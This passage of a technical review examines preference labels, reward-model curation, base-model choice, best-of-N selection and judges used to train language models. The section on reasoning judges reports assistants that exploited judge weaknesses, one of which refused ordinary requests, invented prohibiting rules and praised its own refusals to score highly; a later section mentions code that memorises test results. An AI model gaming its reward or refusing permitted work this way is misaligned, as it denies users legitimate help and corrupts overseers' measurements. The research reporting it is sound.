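If annotators accidentally mislabel a share e of pairs in which one answer is plainly correct, the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the correct answer scores ln((1 − e)/e) higher than the incorrect one. That gap is about 2.6 when 7% of the labels are wrong and about 1.1 when 25% are wrong, so the reward model ranks the correct answer first in both cases, but by a smaller margin with the noisier labels.

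Accidental errors also increase the number of pairs a model needs. By a common rule of thumb, this number grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate, so training on the set with 25% errors takes about three times as many pairs as training on the set with 7%.

Systematic labeling errors, such as preferring the program with better comments, are more harmful than random errors because collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't correct them.

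### How Skywork checked its labels

Liu and colleagues at Skywork suspected that narrow coverage, machine-written labels and weak quality control were limiting reward models. They started with the company's 80,000 pairs from 2024 and worked through about a million pairs in eight rounds.

Language models first recorded each pair's task type, whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was and what a good answer should offer, and wrote a short guideline for judging the pair. Human annotators then chose the better answer. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult other language models but couldn't leave the decision to them. The researchers used these human-checked "gold" pairs for testing and trained the reward model on "silver" pairs labeled by language models.

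In each round, they tested the current reward model on the gold pairs and looked for new pairs similar to the ones it found difficult. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the gold label, the number of similar pairs retrieved was

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

A gold pair therefore brought in eight new pairs if the model got it wrong, four if the model got it right with a probability of 0.6, and one if the model got it right with a probability of 0.9. Several language models then labeled the new pairs, with up to eight similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers combined each model's repeated votes and then combined the results across models.

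The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs and involved no people. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the researchers kept the pair as it was. Otherwise, they sent it to the language models. They also trained a second reward model only on human-checked pairs. In a further filter, they kept a label if this second model and either the first reward model or the language models agreed with it.

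Fewer than 20 human annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or less than half a percent of the 26 million pairs in the final set. At the reported cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, the labels cost about $8,000 to $82,000 in total.

### Agreement with the gold labels

To compare labeling methods, Liu and colleagues relabeled the gold pairs in four ways and counted how often each method reproduced the gold label.

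| Labeling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with retrieved human-checked examples | 93% | 84% |

If the gold labels are right, the full method reduces errors on objective pairs from 25% to 7%. But the annotators used search engines and language models to produce these labels. For many objective pairs, a language model had marked each answer correct or incorrect before an annotator read it. A method that uses similar tools will tend to reproduce the same labels, including any mistakes, which may partly explain its 12-point lead over unaided people. Still, people without such tools probably miss errors. Liu and colleagues found language models more reliable than their annotators on mathematics and code, because the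 annotators weren't experts in every area.

"Objective" also has a looser meaning here than in JudgeBench. Language models assigned the category, which covers pairs with an uncontroversial preference, even those without an answer key.

When Liu and colleagues tested the labeling models against answer keys, a combined vote of all the language models scored 89.6% on PPE Correctness and 87.8% on JudgeBench. The best Skywork reward model scored 87.2% and 83.4%, though it did better than the combined vote on most of the other benchmarks. The vote included reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. A scalar reward model writes no reasoning of its own, but some of its skill at recognizing correct answers may come from reasoning that other models wrote while labeling its training data.

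### Better labels and reward model scores

Liu and colleagues also tested whether more careful annotation produces a better reward model. They started from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0 and had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
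| The descriptions and guidelines as well | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search and other tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Each gain is measured from the same starting score, so the full procedure added 2.1 points to what annotators achieved with the guidelines. In a preliminary check, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the choice of pairs could explain the gain of 0.4, but the gain of 3.2 is much too large for that.

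In a separate comparison, relabeling by language models alone raised the score by only 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-checked examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than their unaided labels did. Both experiments cover only the first of the eight rounds. The scores are averages over benchmarks that include chat and safety, so they don't show how much of the improvement was in judging correctness.

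*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a simpler filter, which discards any pair where the verdict of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large language model, contradicts the label. The paper applies it to pairs from four public sources, including Skywork's 2024 set. The filter removes many mislabeled pairs, but it also removes correctly labeled pairs that the model misjudges, which are likely to be the hardest ones.

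### Adding pairs with and without curation

Using an early version of their dataset, Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs and got a reward model no better than the one they had started with. This suggests that the errors in public labels are not all accidental, because adding more labels should still help if they were. With curated labels, the score kept rising as they added data. Fewer than 300,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to pass the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters.

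The next table gives average scores from the first stage. Human guidance means that the language models saw some pairs checked by people as examples. For the columns with flipping, the researchers also swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in discarded pairs and put those pairs back into the training data.

| Rounds completed | Original labels | Human-guided filter | Human-guided filter, with flipping | Automatic filter | Automatic filter, with flipping |
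|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

Flipping labels helped only when people had guided the filter, which makes sense because flipping requires knowing which labels are wrong. People who checked samples of the flipped labels for Liu and colleagues agreed with 92% of the flips when the two new reward models had selected the pairs, but with only 60% when Skywork's two reward models from 2024 had selected them. About two in five of those flips therefore introduced an error.

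The experimental Skywork model was trained on the 26 million curated pairs plus flipped pairs from the 14 million that the filters had discarded. It scored 87.2% on PPE Correctness, compared with 83.4% for the regular model. Flipped pairs may be especially useful because they include cases where the original labeler chose the worse answer because it was longer or tidier. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation and describe the benefit as a purely empirical observation.

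Even after the two reward models were used to filter the labels, people agreed with only 86% of a sample of those that remained. If that rate held for all 26 million training pairs, people would disagree with more than three million of the labels, though some of those disagreements would be matters of taste.

Liu and colleagues also trained reward models on 39 public preference datasets, one at a time and all together. The model trained on the best single dataset averaged 69.4, and the one trained on all 39 averaged 68.9. None of these models scored above 64.4% on PPE Correctness, almost 20 points below the regular 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Skywork also built its curated set from public data, so better selection and labels must explain much of that difference.

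### WorldPM's 15 million forum comparisons

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had more success in *WorldPM* with pairs that no one had checked individually. They took 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs and measured how the loss on other test sets changed as the amount of data grew.

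On tests with checkable answers, the effect of more data depended on model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't improve on any of the six tests, which covered code, mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two, but its loss rose on GPQA and HumanEvalPack. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six.

No model improved with more data on tests of subjective preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that these tests favor long or elaborate answers, while their models relied less on style as training continued. The common summary of this work, that objective judgments improve with scale and subjective ones don't, is accurate only for the largest model.

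These results are for loss, not accuracy. If a reward model scores the wrong answer one point above the right one, the loss for that pair is about 1.3, and if the gap is three points, the loss is about 3.0. A model's loss can therefore rise without it getting any more pairs wrong, if it becomes more confident in its mistakes.

The WorldPM results fit Skywork's better than they first seem to. Skywork found little benefit from uncurated data with an 8-billion-parameter model, and WorldPM found mixed results at 7 billion. A much larger model might benefit more from Skywork's uncurated pairs too. But the labels also differ, since many public datasets contain preferences chosen by language models, while StackExchange votes come from readers, some of whom know the subject well.

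WorldPM's training results suggest why large amounts of data can help. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. With more data, its accuracy kept rising on the pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer and stayed about the same on the others. The model relied heavily on length at first and needed many counterexamples to learn what else mattered.

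The source of the pairs affected the model's score even when the number of pairs stayed the same. Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On the objective part of PPE, it scored 62.1% with StackExchange data, 59.4% with Reddit and 57.7% with Quora. Training only on data from StackExchange's mathematics board gave 62.0%, although the test also covers code, general knowledge and instruction-following. Narrow training data did little harm here, whereas in the Themis experiments, models trained on one programming criterion did much worse on the others.

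### The same data with different base models

Liu and colleagues used their curated pairs to train reward models from a dozen base models. The table lists nine of them, from largest to smallest.

| Base model | JudgeBench | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9 | 82.0 | 86.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.0 | 83.4 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.4 | 75.1 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.1 | 73.9 | 79.6 |
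| Gemma-3-4B | 76.0 | 73.7 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.5 | 74.7 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.2 | 72.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.4 | 76.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 73.5 | 73.8 | 78.4 |

The reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.6 points higher on JudgeBench and 8.3 points higher on PPE Correctness than the one built on Qwen3-8B, although the two base models are almost the same size. The gap was wider on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The Llama version got 86.5% of these right, compared with 70.1% for the Qwen version.

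Liu and colleagues don't explain this gap. It isn't a general advantage of Llama models, since Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B scored almost the same on the hard RM-Bench pairs (67.8% and 67.9%). Moving up to 8 billion parameters added almost 19 points for Llama but only about two for Qwen.

One possible cause is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. In early experiments, the researchers used a rate of 0.000001 for all 8-billion-parameter models. For the final runs, they used 0.000003 for every model, which may have suited some base models better than others. Another possibility is that the reward models used for filtering were based on Llama, so the remaining pairs were easier for a Llama model to learn. That wouldn't explain why the 3-billion-parameter Llama had no advantage or why Gemma-2-9B did so well. Repeating the runs with several learning rates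 would be a simple test of the first explanation.

Skywork's 2024 models also show that a bigger base model doesn't guarantee better judgments. *AdaJudge* (2026) notes that the versions based on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B used the same data and training objective. After Skywork removed pairs that might have overlapped with RewardBench and retrained both models, the 8B model scored 62.5% on PPE Correctness and the 27B model scored 61.9%. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the larger model scored 42.1%, below the smaller model's 49.3%.

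### Forty base models, one small dataset

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, on the same small preference dataset. They tried ten learning rates for each model and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench.

Llama models were the most popular base at the time, but the best alternatives of similar size scored 3% to 14% higher in relative terms. Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models consistently outperformed their Llama counterparts. Skywork's models ranked differently on the same benchmark, with Llama-3.1-8B at 96.4%, Gemma-2-9B at 95.0% and Qwen2.5-7B at 91.7%. The best base for a small dataset may therefore not be the best for one of 26 million pairs. Ahrabian and colleagues acknowledge that larger datasets might change how some of their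 models behave.

Ahrabian and colleagues also compared reward models built on versions of a single Llama model from different stages of its training as an assistant. In the reasoning category, which contains mathematics and code, the reward model built on the original pretrained version scored 79.1%. The one built on a version that had learned to imitate good answers scored 85.8%. The score fell to 80.1% when the starting version had also been through preference training, and to 78.5% when it had then been through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This last result is surprising because that kind of reinforcement learning is meant to improve problem-solving. It comes from one family of models, and the researchers call for further investigation.

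In *WorldPM*, a larger base model helped much more with knowledge than with mathematics. The table gives PPE accuracy for Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, trained on three ordinary preference datasets but not on the forum data. The scores are adjusted for differences in style between the answers.

| Preference data | MMLU-Pro, 7B | MMLU-Pro, 72B | Code, 7B | Code, 72B | Math, 7B | Math, 72B |
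|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs) | 63.6 | 70.2 | 72.2 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback (about 100,000) | 65.6 | 72.4 | 69.8 | 75.0 | 71.8 | 72.8 |
| RLHFlow (about 800,000) | 68.0 | 79.0 | 75.1 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 79.4 |

The larger model scored 7 to 11 points higher on MMLU-Pro with every dataset, but its mathematics score was never more than about a point higher. This supports the idea that judging exam questions depends partly on how many facts the base model has stored. On code, the larger model did better only with the two larger datasets. A reward model evidently needs enough preference data to make full use of a strong base model.

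The forum data could partly make up for a small preference dataset. When Wang and colleagues trained the larger model on the 15 million forum pairs before HelpSteer2, its code score rose from 70.5% to 78.8% and its MMLU-Pro score from 70.2% to 75.0%. With the RLHFlow data, the same extra training added less than half a point to either score, but 3.7 points in mathematics.

### Evidence from outside Skywork

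The evidence for Skywork's curation method comes from Skywork itself, and no independent team appears to have repeated the experiments. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect support. In four of the five open datasets it covers, a separate reward model, FsfairX, scored the chosen answer higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs.

FsfairX makes many mistakes of its own, scoring only 61.1% on PPE Correctness in Skywork's tests, so this doesn't mean that 20% to 30% of the labels are wrong. But Djuhera and colleagues also used its scores, along with ratings of prompt quality, to select a mixture 30% smaller than the best of the five datasets. Assistants trained on this mixture did better on key benchmarks than those trained on that dataset. This result supports careful selection in general, but the assistants were trained directly on preference pairs,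 so it doesn't show whether selection improves reward models.

Other teams have tested Skywork's finished models. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version did well on ordinary correctness pairs in the Themis comparison. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested the Llama-3.1-8B version on 291 pairs of answers to see whether it could predict when people want an assistant to use stored information about them. It agreed with people 52.9% of the time, compared with 81.2% on Skywork's internal test of human preferences. Always making the more common choice would have scored 55.0% on the memory test. That test concerns taste rather than correctness, but it shows how much results can change when outsiders choose the task.

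Skywork has released the reward models, but it is unclear whether the curated pairs are public. Liu and colleagues' announcement links to the models, a code repository and the technical report, but not to the dataset. The original pairs came from public collections, so another team could gather much of the same raw material, but without Skywork's gold labels it would have to repeat the human annotation before testing the method.

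## What accuracy means when scores select answers or train models

Pairwise accuracy weights every pair equally. Training and best-of-N sampling depend much more on the highest-scoring answers, so a few badly overrated answers can do more damage than many small errors lower in the ranking.

### A rare mistake in a large sample

Suppose an assistant gets a hard question right half the time. One in 16 of its wrong answers ends with a confident but false claim to have checked the result, and the reward model scores those answers above all others. It scores every other wrong answer below every correct one. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, it scores the correct answer higher 15 times out of 16, for a pairwise accuracy of 93.75%.

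The overrated answers make up 1/32 of everything the assistant writes, and ordinary wrong answers make up 15/32. Best-of-N succeeds if the sample contains at least one correct answer and no overrated one, which has a probability of

(31/32)^N − (15/32)^N

| Answers sampled (N) | Picks a correct answer | With a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 72% | 75% |
| 4 | 83% | 94% |
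| 8 | 77% | over 99% |
| 16 | 60% | over 99% |
| 32 | 36% | over 99% |

Sampling more answers helps at first because at least one is more likely to be correct. But with 32 answers, there is a 64% chance that at least one is overrated, and picking at random would work better than using the reward model. This kind of decline is called over-optimization.

A reward model with low pairwise accuracy can also be good at selecting answers. Suppose a model gives top scores to a quarter of all correct answers and scores everything else at random. Its pairwise accuracy is only 62.5%, but it would pick a correct answer from 32 about 99% of the time, because only one correct answer needs to get a top score.

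### Best-of-N results on PPE

PPE Correctness has 32 answers to each prompt, so Frick and colleagues could directly measure how well reward models select correct answers. For each reward model, they plotted how often the highest-scoring of K answers was correct, for K from 1 to 32. They recorded the curve's peak, its value at K = 32 and its average squared distance from the curve for perfect selection. If the value at K = 32 is below the peak, selection has over-optimized the reward model's score.

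Many reward models did so on MBPP-Plus, the programming part of the test. Several also judged pairs poorly there. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward preferred the correct program in 49% of pairs and InternLM2-7B-Reward in 44%. Always choosing the longer program would have been right in only 31% of pairs, so a reward model that favors length would tend to pick worse programs as the number of candidates grows.

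Skywork also published best-of-N curves for its 2025 reward models, and the 1.7-billion-parameter version stopped improving on GPQA as N increased. Some answers marked correct on GPQA are lucky guesses, which may limit how much any selector can gain from a larger sample.

Frick and colleagues didn't plot curves for prompted judges, because such judges can't easily compare 32 answers at once. PPE therefore compares reward models with prompted judges only on pairs of answers. A reasoning judge with higher pairwise accuracy than a reward model might still be worse at choosing from a large sample, or its advantage might be larger there.

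### Nine reward models and the assistants they trained

To find out which benchmark scores predict success in training, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first had Llama write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Most prompts came from real chats, and 500 each came from MMLU-Pro and MATH. Each reward model scored all the answers. Its top-scoring answer became "chosen" and its answer at a randomly drawn rank became "rejected", with the same rank used for every reward model.

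The researchers then trained the assistant on each set of pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts it to favor the chosen answers without further scoring during training. They put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

| Reward model | Average accuracy on PPE Correctness | Arena score of the trained assistant |
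|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61 | 1189 |
| None (assistant before training) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61 | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement. The most accurate one also produced the best assistant, but among the other eight, higher accuracy did not always produce a better assistant. InternLM's 20-billion-parameter reward model was three points more accurate than its 7-billion-parameter one, yet its assistant's Arena score was 31 points lower.

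The correlation between average correctness accuracy and Arena score, calculated from the table, is about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Mathematics was the best single predictor, as Frick and colleagues also report, with a correlation of about 0.75. The correlation was 0.49 for MMLU-Pro, 0.41 for programming and 0.15 for GPQA. These figures are very uncertain because they are based on only nine reward models. The 95% interval for mathematics runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, and the programming interval includes zero.

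A reward model's accuracy at predicting people's votes on pairs of answers was a better predictor of the Arena results than its accuracy at judging correctness. The researchers reported a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark's overall scores and the Arena results. Using each reward model's scores in its weakest categories instead of its average raised the correlation to as much as 0.80, perhaps because training can exploit a weakness in any one area. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing assistants overall barely predicted the results, and RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them.

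The best-of-N measures were less useful here than pairwise accuracy. Frick and colleagues suggest that this is because DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so the assistant has less opportunity to find ones the reward model overrates. They expect the best-of-N measures to matter more for training methods with a higher risk of over-optimization.

The experiment measured which assistants people preferred, so it can't show whether a reward model that judges facts or code well produces an assistant that answers more factual or coding questions correctly. But one result suggests that correctness scores capture something other than style. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, human-preference accuracy predicted them slightly less well, while correctness accuracy predicted them as well as before.

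### Good at selection, poor in training

Malik and colleagues tested both uses with RewardBench 2. For selection, they had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an assistant trained only to imitate good answers, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, factual questions, instruction-following and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answers it scored highest.

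Average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with average scores in this best-of-16 test. The benchmark's factuality section best predicted how well models selected answers, and its mathematics section was a good guide to both mathematics and programming. RewardBench 2 resembles best-of-N selection more closely than a test with pairs does, because each of its questions has one correct answer among four.

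The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak assistant because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference. The high correlation therefore applies to an assistant whose answers vary a lot in quality. It may be lower for a strong assistant that makes few mistakes, and those mistakes may be harder to catch.

For training, Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO). In PPO, unlike in DPO, the assistant writes new answers throughout training and the reward model scores them. They started from the same Tulu assistant, which averaged 54.1 across nine benchmarks before PPO. The best-of-16 and PPO columns below cover different sets of tasks, so only scores within a column are comparable.

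| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu family, trained on Tulu prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three weak ones from the same family | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two from the Tulu family, trained only on Skywork data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

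Very poor reward models harmed the assistants trained with them or helped them little. But among the nine good matches in the first row, a higher benchmark score brought no further benefit. The best assistant scored 60.7, and the reward model used to train it scored only 55.6 on RewardBench 2.

The Llama-based reward models were the best at selecting answers but among the worst for training. The one with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, also had the best selection score, yet training with it raised the assistant's average only from 54.1 to 54.5. Malik and colleagues attribute the poor training results to a mismatch between the reward model's base model and the assistant. The two differ only slightly in training history, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from the same pretrained Llama model. Malik and colleagues saw a smaller drop when the reward model had been trained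 on different prompts from those used in PPO.

Changing the limit on how far the assistant could move from its starting point didn't close the gap for the Llama-based models. Still, the finding is based on three reward models and one starting assistant, and the researchers could use only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the assistant. They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to a suitable base, instead of downloading the finished model.

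Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model that always scores correct answers slightly above wrong ones is 100% accurate, but such small differences may provide little signal for training. Malik and colleagues cite research by Razin and colleagues showing that both a reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores affect training.

A related problem arises when several answers are equally right. If the task is to name a color of the rainbow, a reward model might score "red" far above "green" and "green" only slightly above "brown". Its ranking is correct, but training on these scores would push the assistant toward "red" more strongly than away from "brown". RewardBench 2 has 102 questions of this kind, which test whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

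### What happens when an assistant trains against a judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges for training language models. For a consistent standard, the researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the reference judge. It scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to give the same scores.

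The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score immediately, much as a scalar reward model does. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning. The researchers used each judge's scores to train small assistants and had the reference judge score the results.

Every assistant trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually got top or nearly top scores from that judge, while its scores from the reference judge fell. The assistants had learned to exploit weaknesses in the small judges that the reference judge didn't share. Larger non-reasoning judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this.

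With the reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose too, slowly at first and then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. But these scores alone are not enough to conclude that reasoning judges solved the problem. Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers from one of the most successful assistants, and every one refused an ordinary request, invented a rule that prohibited it and added text that praised the refusal as correct.

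The strategy worked on both the small judge and the reference judge, even after the researchers added instructions aimed at this pattern. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which judged the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter assistant scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative-writing part, slightly above DeepSeek-R1. In a separate run with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, the assistant scored 90.8% by similar means.

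The next table shows how closely each judge agreed with the reference judge before it was used to train an assistant, and what happened during that training. An agreement score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference scores of the trained assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Fell |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with written criteria | 89.7 | Fell |
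| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell |
| Reasoning, 4B, imitation first | 85.9 | Rose |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitation first | 89.3 | Rose |

Agreement doesn't predict the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement, which received criteria written by the reference judge, led to the same decline as the other non-reasoning judges. Two reasoning judges with almost identical agreement led to opposite results. The agreement test used 738 examples of existing answers, none from an assistant that had a thousand training steps in which to find a judge's weaknesses, so it couldn't measure how a judge would score such answers.

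The scores seem to have risen because the small judges imitated the reference judge's reasoning. Imitation may have given them some of the same weaknesses, so that the reference judge overrated the same answers they did. That would explain the rising scores even if reasoning judges are no safer. The experiment also used general requests without answer keys, so it didn't test these judges on mathematics or code.

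### Judges with an answer key

Persuasive writing has much less influence when the reward comes from an answer key, but the training system still has to check whether the assistant's answer matches the key, which might list "0.5" where the assistant wrote "one half". Some developers use fixed rules for this, as DeepSeek did for R1, partly to prevent the assistant from exploiting a learned judge. Others use a language model to judge matches more precisely, as ByteDance did for Seed1.5-Thinking.

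Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *VerifyBench*. They collected 1,000 reasoning questions with reference answers from 41 sources and matched each with one correct and one wrong answer from a language model. At least two people checked every label. The judge sees the question, the reference answer and one of the model's answers, and decides whether the model's answer is correct. This is closer to what training requires than choosing from a pair, because both answers in a pair can be wrong.

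The researchers also built a harder set of 1,000 answers on which five strong judges had split three to two. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | Whole standard set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify (fixed rules) | 83.6 | 72.0 | 19.4 | 8.6 | 45.9 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 94.0 | 99.0 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 90.2 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 93.2 | 72.6 |
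| Qwen3-4B | 95.2 | 91.6 | 93.6 | 87.6 | 92.0 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.4 | 41.0 | 37.6 | 53.6 | 44.2 | 25.6 |

On the standard set, even a four-billion-parameter model was right 92% of the time. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that judges reach about 95% accuracy when given the correct answer.

Half of the answers in the standard set are wrong, so a checker that rejected everything would score 50%. Math-verify, a program designed for mathematics, scored 8.6% on text, probably because it often returned no usable verdict. On numbers in the hard set, it scored 76.2%, higher than any of the language models tested.

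Scores on the hard set are also less informative than they look, because 709 of its 1,000 answers are wrong. Rejecting every answer would score 70.9%, and the best judge scored less than two points higher. The researchers selected these answers because strong judges disagreed about them, so the small margin doesn't mean the judges learned nothing from the key. Yan and colleagues also observed that larger models were more likely to accept wrong answers.

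Wrongly accepted answers matter most when the assistant usually fails. Suppose it solves a problem 10% of the time, and a judge with Qwen3-32B's 95.8% accuracy is equally likely to misjudge correct and wrong answers. Out of 100 attempts, the judge would accept on average 9.6 of the 10 correct answers and 3.8 of the 90 wrong ones, so about 28% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

### When tests and keys are wrong or missing

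Random errors of this kind weaken the training signal but still leave correct answers with more reward on average. A consistent error in an answer key or test is worse. If the key lists the wrong option, training repeatedly rewards that option and penalizes the right one. A more accurate judge would only apply the wrong key more reliably.

Program tests can accept faulty code or reject working code. If the tests cover only 7, 10, 97 and 100, training would reward the faulty prime-checker, and would equally reward a program that just stores the right results for those four numbers. A test can also reject working code by requiring a detail that the task never specified, such as a particular order for items in a list. More varied inputs help with the first problem, but the second requires someone to correct the test.

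Test suites also can't distinguish programs by qualities they don't measure, so two programs that pass every test get the same reward even if one is unreadable. A reward model can rank them, but if developers add its score to the test result, they need to stop a high score for style from making up for a failed test, for example by using the reward model only to rank programs that pass.

For many tasks, no such check exists. Yan and colleagues left out questions that didn't fit their four answer types, such as proofs and open-ended prompts. Much real software can't run outside the project it belongs to, and a long factual answer may contain 20 claims without a reference for any of them. Developers can sometimes check parts of such an answer by looking up a date or running one function. The remaining parts still need a judge that works without a reference answer. Even if that judge is accurate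 on existing answers, it may not stay accurate when developers use its scores to train a model.
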